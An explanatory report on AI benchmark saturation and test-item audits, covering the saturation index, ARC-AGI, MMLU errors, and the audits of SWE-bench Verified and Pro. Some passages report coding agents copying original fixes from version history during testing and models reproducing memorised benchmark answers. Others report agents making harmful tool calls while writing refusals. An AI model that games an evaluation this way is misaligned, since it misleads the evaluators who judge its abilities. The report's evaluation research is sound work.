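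Refusal training seems to carry over only partly to tool use. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when tools are present, models still hold information about whether a request is harmful, but turn it into a refusal differently. Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present in four of the five models they tested. Restoring the signal prevented only some of the unsafe tool calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

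*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also reports a split between written refusals and tool calls, with 33.6% of the harmful calls in its experiments accompanied by a written refusal in the same turn. In a small pilot, however, training on written refusals alone reduced harmful calls for three combinations of model and training recipe without impairing harmless tool use. Other models trained with the same recipe repeated tool-call tokens or stopped calling tools for harmless requests. A chat refusal score may therefore predict an agent's behaviour for some models, but a tester has to run the agent to find out which ones.

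### Old tests that still give a warning

A safety test with an outdated interface can still detect when a model becomes less safe. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) ran RealToxicityPrompts on several chat models and on deliberately corrupted versions of them, with almost the same sampling settings throughout. Google's Gemma was the least toxic of the original models, but its corrupted version was the most toxic of all. A developer who ran the old test after each round of training would have noticed the increase in toxicity.

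This works because it compares two versions of one model through the same interface, and because the result was bad. If a model starts producing abuse when it completes sentences, the problem deserves attention even if nobody will use the model for autocomplete. A clean result is much weaker evidence, as the Llama 2 refusals showed. The same is true of chat refusal tests. If a model complies with dangerous requests in chat, its developer has a reason to delay release without waiting for an agent test, but a high refusal rate doesn't show that the model is safe to use with tools.

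Even an agent test can mislead developers deciding whether to release a model if the deployed product has a different system prompt. In Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls 73% of the time when the prompt reminded it to check authorisation and 16% of the time when the prompt encouraged it to use tools. A developer who tested only with the reminder would not know how the model behaves when a customer leaves it out.

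## Leaderboard statistics on benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the top leaderboard scores on 60 text benchmarks to find out how common saturation is. They presented the study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

Under their definition, a benchmark is saturated only if its top models score near the ceiling and are too close to tell apart statistically. If the models are that close but score well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better model could still pull ahead.

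### How the study chose its benchmarks

The researchers first collected 190 benchmarks from 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. A search of highly cited papers added only two more.

The team kept text-only benchmarks that had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard with several models. Benchmarks from the developers' documents also had to appear in at least five of those documents. This left too few benchmarks of some kinds, such as multilingual ones, to study, so the team searched for more and ended up with 60 benchmarks.

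Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, including its release date, number of items, answer format and who wrote the questions. A second person reviewed each entry. The researchers also copied the top five models' scores from a leaderboard.

This procedure favours benchmarks that developers kept using. A test that everyone dropped within a year would rarely appear in five reports or have an up-to-date leaderboard, so these 60 benchmarks can't show what share of all benchmarks is saturated.

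### The saturation index

Let $s_1$ and $s_5$ be the scores of the best and fifth-best models, written as fractions, and let $n$ be the number of test items. The study first replaces $n$ with a much smaller "effective" size, then estimates the standard error of the gap between the two scores:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}, \qquad SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

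It then divides the gap by this error and turns the result into an index between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$S$ is 1 if the top five models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of $S$ of at least 0.9 very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything smaller very low.

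Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 86% on a benchmark with 10,000 items. The effective size is 100, so the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.09 + 0.1204)/100}$, or about 4.6 points. The four-point gap gives an $R$ of 0.87 and a moderate $S$ of 0.47. If the benchmark had only 400 items, the effective size would be 20 and the standard error 10.3 points, which would give a high $S$ of 0.86.

The usual formula for the standard error uses $n$ itself. With $n = 10{,}000$, the standard error in this example would be less than half a point, the gap would be 8.7 times the standard error, and $S$ would be about $10^{-33}$.

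Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of $n$ because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With $n$ itself, the largest benchmarks would get very low indices almost regardless of how close the models were. Ignoring size altogether would discard information about precision, so the square root is a compromise.

The usual error is also unreliable here because it covers only the luck of which questions are on the test. Changing the scaffold or repeating the run can move an agent's score by several points, however many items the test has. The square root allows for this only crudely. It puts the error at 10 points for a 400-item test, far more than reruns would normally explain. The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for testing whether their top models differ.

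The study's appendix works through five benchmarks. The last column of the table below adds the gap in ordinary standard errors, calculated using the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Index $S$ | Category | Gap in ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | Very high | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | Very high | 1.4 |
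| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | High | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Moderate | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Low | 8.7 |

Five equally good models would still get different scores by chance. If their errors were independent, the best would lead the fifth by about 1.6 times the ordinary standard error of the difference between two scores on average, and by more than 2.7 times about one time in 20. The gaps on LiveBench and MATH-500 could easily be due to chance. The gap on LiveCodeBench is slightly too large for chance to be a likely explanation, so its top models probably differ in ability even though its saturation is "high".

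The categories also fit poorly with another rule in the study, under which top models count as statistically alike if $R$ is at most 1.96. Humanity's Last Exam has an $R$ of 1.23, so its top five models count as alike even though their scores span 11 points. Akhtar and colleagues sensibly describe the benchmark as still separating models well.

A bigger limitation is that the index doesn't measure how close the scores are to the ceiling. The study uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so a high $S$ can mean either saturation or stagnation. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its best models scored only about 79%. For the same gap between scores, the formula gives a higher index in the middle of the scale, where the standard error is largest. On a 1,000-item test, scores of 51% and 50% give an $S$ of 0.99, while 99% and 98% give 0.90. Some benchmarks the study counts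 as saturated may therefore only have stagnated.

### What the 60 benchmarks show

Of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, 14 were very high. The saturation rate was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old, but this trend was not statistically significant. The rate for the younger benchmarks is perhaps more striking, because it means many tests stop separating the leading models within two years of release.

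Larger test sets were less saturated. In a regression on all the properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. But part of the effect of size comes from the index formula. In the worked example, the same two scores gave an index of 0.47 with 10,000 items and 0.86 with 400. More items do make small differences easier to detect, but the regression can't separate that benefit from the effect of the formula. An index that left out test size would be a fairer check.

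Several features that designers might hope would protect a benchmark made no reliable difference:

- The 56 public benchmarks and the four private ones had similar levels of saturation.
- So did the 28 with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and the 31 with open-ended answers.
- Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49, which largely explains the difference.
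- Highly cited benchmarks were more saturated, but not significantly so once the researchers allowed for age.

Expert-written benchmarks were somewhat less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The study names BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles as expert-written tests that remained unsaturated after long use.

### How firm the findings are

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the settings of the index. Of the 60 benchmarks, 48% stayed in the same category when they used the top three models instead of the top five, 23% when they ignored test size, and 18% (11 benchmarks) when they used the full number of items. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.92.

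The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the chosen settings. Using the full number of items lowers every index, so the count of 29 saturated benchmarks could only stay the same or fall. The study better supports comparisons between benchmarks, such as that MATH-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam.

The study's weakest result is its rejection of the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones, because four private benchmarks are far too few to support it. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The data are compatible with private tests lasting much longer than public ones, or no longer at all. A designer can reasonably conclude that keeping a test private doesn't guarantee that it will last, since any test can saturate if models really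 learn to do the task.

Data quality is another problem. Some benchmarks have several leaderboards that use different settings or scoring rules, and many boards are out of date. The team chose among them by visibility, recency and whether someone had verified the results, but inconsistencies remained. An example entry in the appendix lists GPQA Diamond with 564 questions, although it has 198. The index depends directly on the number of questions, so correcting this error raises it from 0.80 to 0.88, though the category stays the same.

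Leaderboards also omit the newest models when developers stop reporting scores on old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 because their developers reported none. If calculated from published scores, the index would compare older models and could stay the same for years while the best models improved. According to the paper, a missing score doesn't prove saturation, since a developer may leave out a test to save money or to look better.

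Finally, the study is a snapshot of leaderboards, so it can't establish why older benchmarks are more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers repeatedly optimise for a fixed target until the differences between their models shrink. Older tests may also be easier because they were written for weaker models. Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked items, were more saturated too, but they were about 20 months older on average.

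### Open-ended answers and the interface

The result on answer formats can be reconciled with Chandak and colleagues' experiment, in which removing the answer options lowered scores on GPQA Diamond and left more room for improvement on a nearly saturated test. Removing the options makes the questions harder once, but models then keep improving on the harder version. MATH-500 never had options, and its top five models still scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

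The leaderboard study also compares different benchmarks, whereas Chandak and colleagues changed the format of the same questions. With about 30 benchmarks in each group, the study could easily miss a moderate benefit from open-ended answers. If 60% of closed-answer benchmarks and 40% of open-ended ones were saturated, the difference could still be due to chance.

The study's "open-ended" category is also broad, covering numerical answers to calculations, programs that have to pass tests, and long tasks with tools. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether agent benchmarks last longer than chat benchmarks. Its results do count against the hope that letting models write freely is enough to keep a test useful.

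The software around the model can also affect the index. The scores of the four Claude models from the CORE-Bench comparison spanned 18 points in HAL's shared scaffold and 36 points in Claude Code. With so few tasks, neither figure is precise, but together they show how a shared scaffold can make models look more alike than they are. A leaderboard that mixes scaffolds can instead show a wide gap that comes mostly from the software. The index's standard error doesn't account for either effect, so low scores that are close together are a reason to check the scaffold before attributing them to the models.

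### A plateau that ended in December 2024

Akhtar and colleagues expect that a stagnated benchmark may separate models again after a major change in how models work. Akhtar and Reuel's slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, so models, which were getting low scores, had plenty of room to improve.

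Making language models bigger hardly helped. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the next version of the puzzles, puts the best score at around 34% in early 2024, although base models had grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020. Among general-purpose language models, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview version of o3, OpenAI's second major reasoning model, had scored 75.7% on 100 non-public puzzles. ARC Prize (2024) also published the scores of earlier models, which show how much scores had changed.

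| Model | Type | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Chat model | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | Chat model | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat model | 14% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning model | 18% |
| o3 (preview) | Reasoning model | 75.7% |

The saturation index for the three chat models alone is 0.58, which is moderate. When the two reasoning models are included, the index for the top three is practically zero. The puzzles and scoring stayed the same, but the kind of model being tested changed. Retiring ARC-AGI-1 in 2023 because language models made no progress on it would have removed one of the clearest signs that reasoning models could do something new.

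OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training. The preview cost about $27 per puzzle, while paying a person cost roughly $5. Its score rose to 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi* explains that the o3 OpenAI released the following April was a different model. The public therefore could not use the one that set the record.

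Some systems were already improving on ARC-AGI-1 before o3. In the 2024 competition, systems built for the puzzles scored well above 34%, and the winner reached 53.5%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, attributes much of that progress to systems that adapt to each puzzle while solving it, for example by training briefly on its examples. The scores of ordinary language models had stagnated, while those of specialized systems using another approach were starting to separate. An evaluator who looks only at the leading chat models could miss this kind of early sign.

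The recovery was also brief. In the same announcement, ARC Prize wrote that ARC-AGI-1 was "now saturating" because a combination of inexpensive competition programs could solve 81% of the private puzzles. Within about a year, the benchmark went from being almost useless for comparing general-purpose models to needing a replacement. ARC-AGI-3 scores have since climbed just as abruptly.

### Whether reasoning models changed what other tests measure

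A new type of model might also change how scores on different benchmarks relate to each other. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for this change in published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. If some models are better than others at everything, a single number for general ability can account for most of the differences in their scores. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation.

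On MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, one such number accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation, with reasoning models excelling at problems that need a long search for the answer and other models at recalling knowledge. If so, a single ranking would miss more of the differences between models than it used to, and a set of old tests could still reveal differences that no single test shows.

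But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Saturation could produce the same pattern. When scores bunch near the top, random errors make up more of the remaining differences, which weakens the correlations between tests even if the models haven't specialised. By late 2024 the best models were close to the maximum score on GSM8K, so this explanation is hard to rule out.

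Krakauer measures a benchmark's power to separate models by the standard deviation of the scores of models released around the same time. This is simpler than the saturation index and includes all the models in the period, not just the first and fifth. But it doesn't account for measurement error, so a small, noisy test can seem to separate models well when much of the spread comes from chance.

### Plateaus and bursts before chat models

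Benchmark scores were already stalling before most people had used a language model. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results up to mid-2021 on 3,765 benchmarks for language and image tasks from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded benchmark results. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from at least three different dates. Few researchers had used the rest, so many were never in use long enough to become obsolete.

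Ott and colleagues tracked the best score over time on benchmarks with a longer history, and used a program to sort 1,079 curves into three groups by shape.

| Shape of the record over time | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The 241 late bursts suggest that ARC-AGI-1 was not a rare exception, since progress had often resumed after a long pause. Ott and colleagues concluded that such bursts were hard to predict, but they didn't determine what caused each one. A new type of model may have led to a burst, or researchers may have returned to a neglected test.

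Missing data may have created some of the plateaus. Ott and colleagues estimated from a sample of papers that the website included only about a third of the papers reporting record results. If a record rose steadily from 50% to 80% but the site missed the middle steps, the curve would look flat and then jump. The researchers also rescaled every curve to run from its lowest to its highest score, so a test stuck at 40% could have the same shape as one that had reached 99%. They therefore treated saturation and stagnation as one pattern.

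Ott and colleagues could see a record stop improving and then improve again, but their curves show little about how close the other top models were. Akhtar and colleagues measured that closeness at only one moment, so they couldn't tell whether a plateau was temporary. Calculating the index for the same benchmarks every few months would show both, provided that developers kept reporting the scores.

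### When saturation means that a task is solved

Saturation is sometimes good news. If a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined ability and the best models all score near its true ceiling, they may have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress this point and describe saturation as neutral in itself. Making such a test harder only to spread out the scores would change the ability it measures, and the new scores might no longer be relevant to the original question.

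MATH-500 is a fairly good example. Its problems come from MATH, on which the best model in the original 2021 paper scored 6.9%. The near-perfect scores of 2025 may partly reflect memorisation, because the study lists contamination among the benchmark's known problems. But Chollet and colleagues note that reasoning systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems were new and much harder. Models that could solve those are unlikely to have only memorised the answers to MATH-500.

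The best models score about 79% on LiveBench, but whether that means the benchmark is saturated depends on how many of its reference answers are wrong. If a fifth of them were wrong, 79% would be close to the highest score a model could get by answering correctly, and the test would be saturated. If they were all right, the models would still be failing more than a fifth of the tasks. Finding out which is true requires checking the questions that the best models get wrong to see whether the error is in the models' answers or in the answer key.

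Even when a benchmark's items are sound, a high score may reflect a narrower ability than its name suggests. Chollet and colleagues warned in January 2026 that the success of reasoning models on ARC-AGI still depended on how well their training covered the subject, and that this had led to new forms of contamination. Keeping the test puzzles private stops a model from memorising their answers, but the model may still have learned a lot about puzzles of that type. Solving new ones is then better evidence of skill with such puzzles than of a general ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

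Saturated benchmarks can also remain useful for simpler decisions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, suggests using them as a coarse filter. A buyer could still use one to see that a new small model is far behind the leaders.

Regulators face the greatest risk when a saturated benchmark was never a valid measure. Akhtar and Reuel call this the worst case because the high scores create false confidence that a question about a model's abilities has been answered. They also say that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, since officials often can't update them as fast as the tests go out of date. Once every new model passes, a valid test with a fixed pass mark could still show whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it could no longer show how far beyond it the newest models are.

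## Audits of test items and the coding benchmarks rejected in 2026

If the best models have stopped at 80% on a benchmark, the remaining items could be too hard or faulty, and the scores alone don't show which. Auditors can find out by reading each item and checking whether a correct answer would be marked correct. In 2026, audits led OpenAI to reject two coding benchmarks within five months, the second of which it had recommended as a replacement for the first.

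### Wrong answers in MMLU

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier audit of a simpler kind of test. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and found errors in more than 9% of the sampled questions. The sample gives small subjects as much weight as large ones, and the estimate for the whole benchmark is lower, at 6.49%.

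Virology had the highest error rate, with errors in 57% of the questions analysed. A third of its questions had the wrong reference answer. In other subjects, many errors came from copying questions out of textbooks and websites. In some chemistry questions, the second half of the question had become option A, and the real option D had disappeared. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

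The ten leading models in the study scored between 55% and 60% on virology, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. Flaws in the test caused most of the failures, so the first set of scores by themselves would have made the models look weak in virology.

The effect on rankings is less clear. Gema and colleagues report that one Llama model rose from 16th place in virology to first once they removed the faulty questions. But it was 16th among more than 50 models and first among ten. On the 43 sound questions that remained, the best and worst of those ten models were only three correct answers apart.

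In law and formal logic, some models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that those models may have memorised the answer key, since knowledge alone shouldn't lead a model to a wrong reference answer. This explanation is plausible for formal logic, where many reference answers are wrong, but the evidence is weaker for law, where a common fault is leaving out which country's law applies. A model that answers according to American law will often match the key without having seen it.

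### How a bug fix becomes a test item

MMLU's items have an answer key that an expert can look up. Coding benchmarks instead use a program that runs the model's code, and faults in that program are harder to see. In SWE-bench, which Princeton researchers introduced in 2023, the hidden tests come from the pull request that resolved the issue. In a pull request, a programmer submits the fix, usually with some tests, for the project's maintainers to merge into the main code.

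OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the scorer runs two groups of tests, and the model's code must pass both. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second passes before and after the fix, and checks whether the change has broken anything else.

This works only if the tests accept any correct fix, but the programmer wrote them to check one particular fix. In an item from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user points out that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether they are missing something. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, so the hidden test checks for a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion that the model can't see.

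OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove such items. In 2024, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of them for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers rated each item, and the team removed any item that drew a serious objection from even one of them, which eliminated 68.3%. The team chose 500 of the rest and called the result SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set had more easy items, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the team had removed impossible ones.

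### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for the cause. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

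| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the code that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One problem comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared for their variables. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import, but that name does not appear in the problem description. A working fix that uses another name fails with an import error before the tests can check what it does.

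One example of the second fault comes from a pull request to the mathematics library sympy that fixed three separate bugs. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the bug described and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. If models could pass them only after seeing the fix, and all the other problems were sound, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was less than three points lower.

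These faults, like the grading errors in CORE-Bench, mattered much less when models were weaker. GPT-4o scored 33.2% and failed 334 problems, so the 82 faulty ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 problems, and the faulty ones could account for up to 85% of those.

Scores have since gone far past the 83.6% cap. In April 2026 Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, gave the top score as 93.9% in the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. A model with that score must have passed more than 50 of the 82 faulty problems. It may have learned the fixes in training. But OpenAI describes the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable without having seen the fix. For example, a model might guess a function's name from the project's conventions. A score above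 the cap is therefore a strong reason to suspect contamination, but not proof of it.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI had warned in 2024 that SWE-bench's problems were probably in the training data of models trained on internet text. Its suspicions grew when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning on this problem included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

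OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised answers. It gave GPT-5 the description, original fix and tests for each problem, and let it question each model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach between turns. A second model rated how much the replies revealed. For the strongest cases, another check made sure that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed the answer.

All three models could reproduce parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for a Django problem after seeing a fragment of the description. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, along with the lines below it that the fix had removed. Gemini, given only a problem's ID, produced details of the description and the fix, including the correct line numbers.

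Memorisation is the only likely explanation for matches this exact. But OpenAI published selected examples and didn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce, so the probe shows that three companies' models were contaminated, but not how many points this added to their scores. The `edit_only` case is also milder than the others, because a programmer who had used Django 4.1 would know about the parameter without having seen the benchmark.

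A 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), found similar evidence in HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short programming problems. Models did better on the problems that most resembled their training data than on those that least resembled it, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of this gap may exist because common types of problem are easier.

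### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes how Scale tried to fix both of the old benchmark's weaknesses. To discourage AI developers from training on the public problems, Scale took all 731 from projects with strict copyleft licences, which restrict how others may reuse the code. It also bought access to private code from startups for another 276 problems. To prevent vague descriptions, people rewrote each one and added a list of requirements. They also checked that the tests were relevant.

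The licences seem to have helped at first. In its February probe, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But by April, according to Ganhotra, OpenAI had added a footnote about evidence of memorisation to its SWE-bench Pro score for GPT-5.5. Anthropic also said in its footnotes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some of the benchmark's problems.

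The best score on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, probably not only because models improved. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's first results but 41.8% in its later table. According to a note, Scale ran some models with a cost limit and at most 50 turns, and the rest with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. If this explains the difference in GPT-5's scores, about a third of the rise in the best score came from loosening these limits.

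OpenAI audited the benchmark in July 2026, as it reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A program read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 problems as suspicious. Those 286 were then reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 problems broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers examined each problem and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

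Both reviews again found the two main faults of SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a problem whose instructions ask for one space while the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Some other descriptions point to the wrong behaviour. A fourth fault raises scores, because some tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

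### Scoring higher than the share of sound problems

The best model scored 80.3%, but only 65.9% of the problems are sound if 34.1% are broken. Part of the difference comes from problems whose tests check too little, since a model can pass those easily. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Adding those problems to the sound ones gives 75.3%, still five points below the top score.

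The agents' review gives a similar result, finding 72.6% of the problems sound and 4.1% with tests that check too little, for a total of 76.7%. By either count, the top model must have passed at least 26 problems with some other fault, and more if it failed any of the sound ones. It could have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original fixes, or found those fixes during the evaluation.

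In May, Datacurve published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, which competes with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that SWE-bench Pro's software gave agents each project's full version history, including the original fix, and that Claude had been reading it during the test. Datacurve also found that about a third of the verdicts it reviewed were wrong, though it had an interest in finding faults in a rival.

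Copying especially helps an agent's score when a benchmark's tests are faulty. An agent that writes its own fix may fail because it chose a different function name from the one the tests expect, while a copied fix passes because the tests were written for it. Such a benchmark can therefore rank an agent that copies above a better agent that writes its own fixes.

In June, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, dropped a set of hard SWE-bench Pro problems from its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from the version history. The set was one of three tests in the index. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on it but between 64 and 84 on the other two. When Artificial Analysis replaced the set with DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The change doesn't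 prove that copying had distorted the old ranking, because DeepSWE's problems also differ in other ways.

### What the auditors did not review

Most of the auditors chose problems that already looked suspicious, so their percentages don't describe the benchmarks as a whole. The 59.4% figure, for example, applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with.

| Audit | Items reviewed | Faulty among those reviewed | Faulty in the whole benchmark |
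|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 2024 | 5,700, chosen at random within subjects | More than 9% | 6.49% (estimate) |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 40 that five leading systems all failed | 35% | 5–10% (estimate) |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 138 that o3 failed at least sometimes | 59.4% | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, 2026 | 286 that a program had flagged | 70% (agents), 87% (engineers) | At least 27.4% or 34.1% |

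For the Epoch AI report *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed 40 of the 85 problems that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved, and found 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85, they estimated that about 6% of the benchmark was invalid. The estimate rose to 10% when they included problems that only one or two systems had solved.

OpenAI's total is higher partly because it reviewed more problems, but it also found faults more often among those it reviewed. If only 35% of its 138 problems had been faulty, the total would have been just under 10%, within Brand and Denain's range. Brand and Denain judged strictly on purpose to get an upper estimate, so strictness doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI had 64 runs per problem, which may have helped it notice correct fixes that the tests rejected.

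Reviewing mainly failures finds tests that reject correct solutions, but it also misses those that accept incorrect ones. OpenAI didn't review the other 362 problems in SWE-bench Verified, so its audit couldn't show how many of the passing solutions were correct.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined AI-written patches that pass the benchmark's tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed some of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Many of their objections were about code quality, which the tests don't measure, but some patches didn't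 solve the problem and others broke other code.

METR also had the maintainers review patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch in only one. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that most of the problems it reviewed had unfair tests. The sample is small, however, and the true rate could be as high as 19%. Also, OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct fix, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge the particular patches that agents had written. A maintainer might refuse a clumsy patch even if the test that rejected it was unfair.

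### The auditor's interest and the makers' replies

OpenAI sells coding models, so it benefits if people stop trusting a benchmark on which its competitors do well. In July, critics accused it of rejecting SWE-bench Pro for this reason. In the headline of *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), the Chinese news portal Sina asked whether OpenAI had a double standard, since it rejected the benchmark just after Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had overtaken OpenAI.

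The timing is weak evidence. OpenAI could hardly have arranged 1,430 reviews (five for each of 286 problems) in a few days, though it could have chosen when to publish them. Artificial Analysis had also dropped the benchmark weeks earlier for a reason of its own. OpenAI's audits were also unflattering to the company, since they showed that its model had memorised fixes and that its recommendation had been a mistake.

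A more serious weakness is that outsiders can't confirm the 249 verdicts or calculate how models rank on the sound problems alone. OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings for every problem in 2024, but in 2026, as Ganhotra points out, it published its findings without saying which problems it had judged broken.

The makers of the two benchmarks mostly didn't dispute the criticism of SWE-bench Verified. Press agreed that the best models had saturated it but said that weaker models still had room to improve. This is a reasonable defence of the test for small models, provided they haven't memorised the fixes. Bing Liu, head of research at Scale AI and a co-author of SWE-bench Pro, told Sawers (*OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, 2026) that the faults OpenAI had listed were "core motivations" for building it. Five months later, OpenAI found the same kinds of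 fault in SWE-bench Pro.

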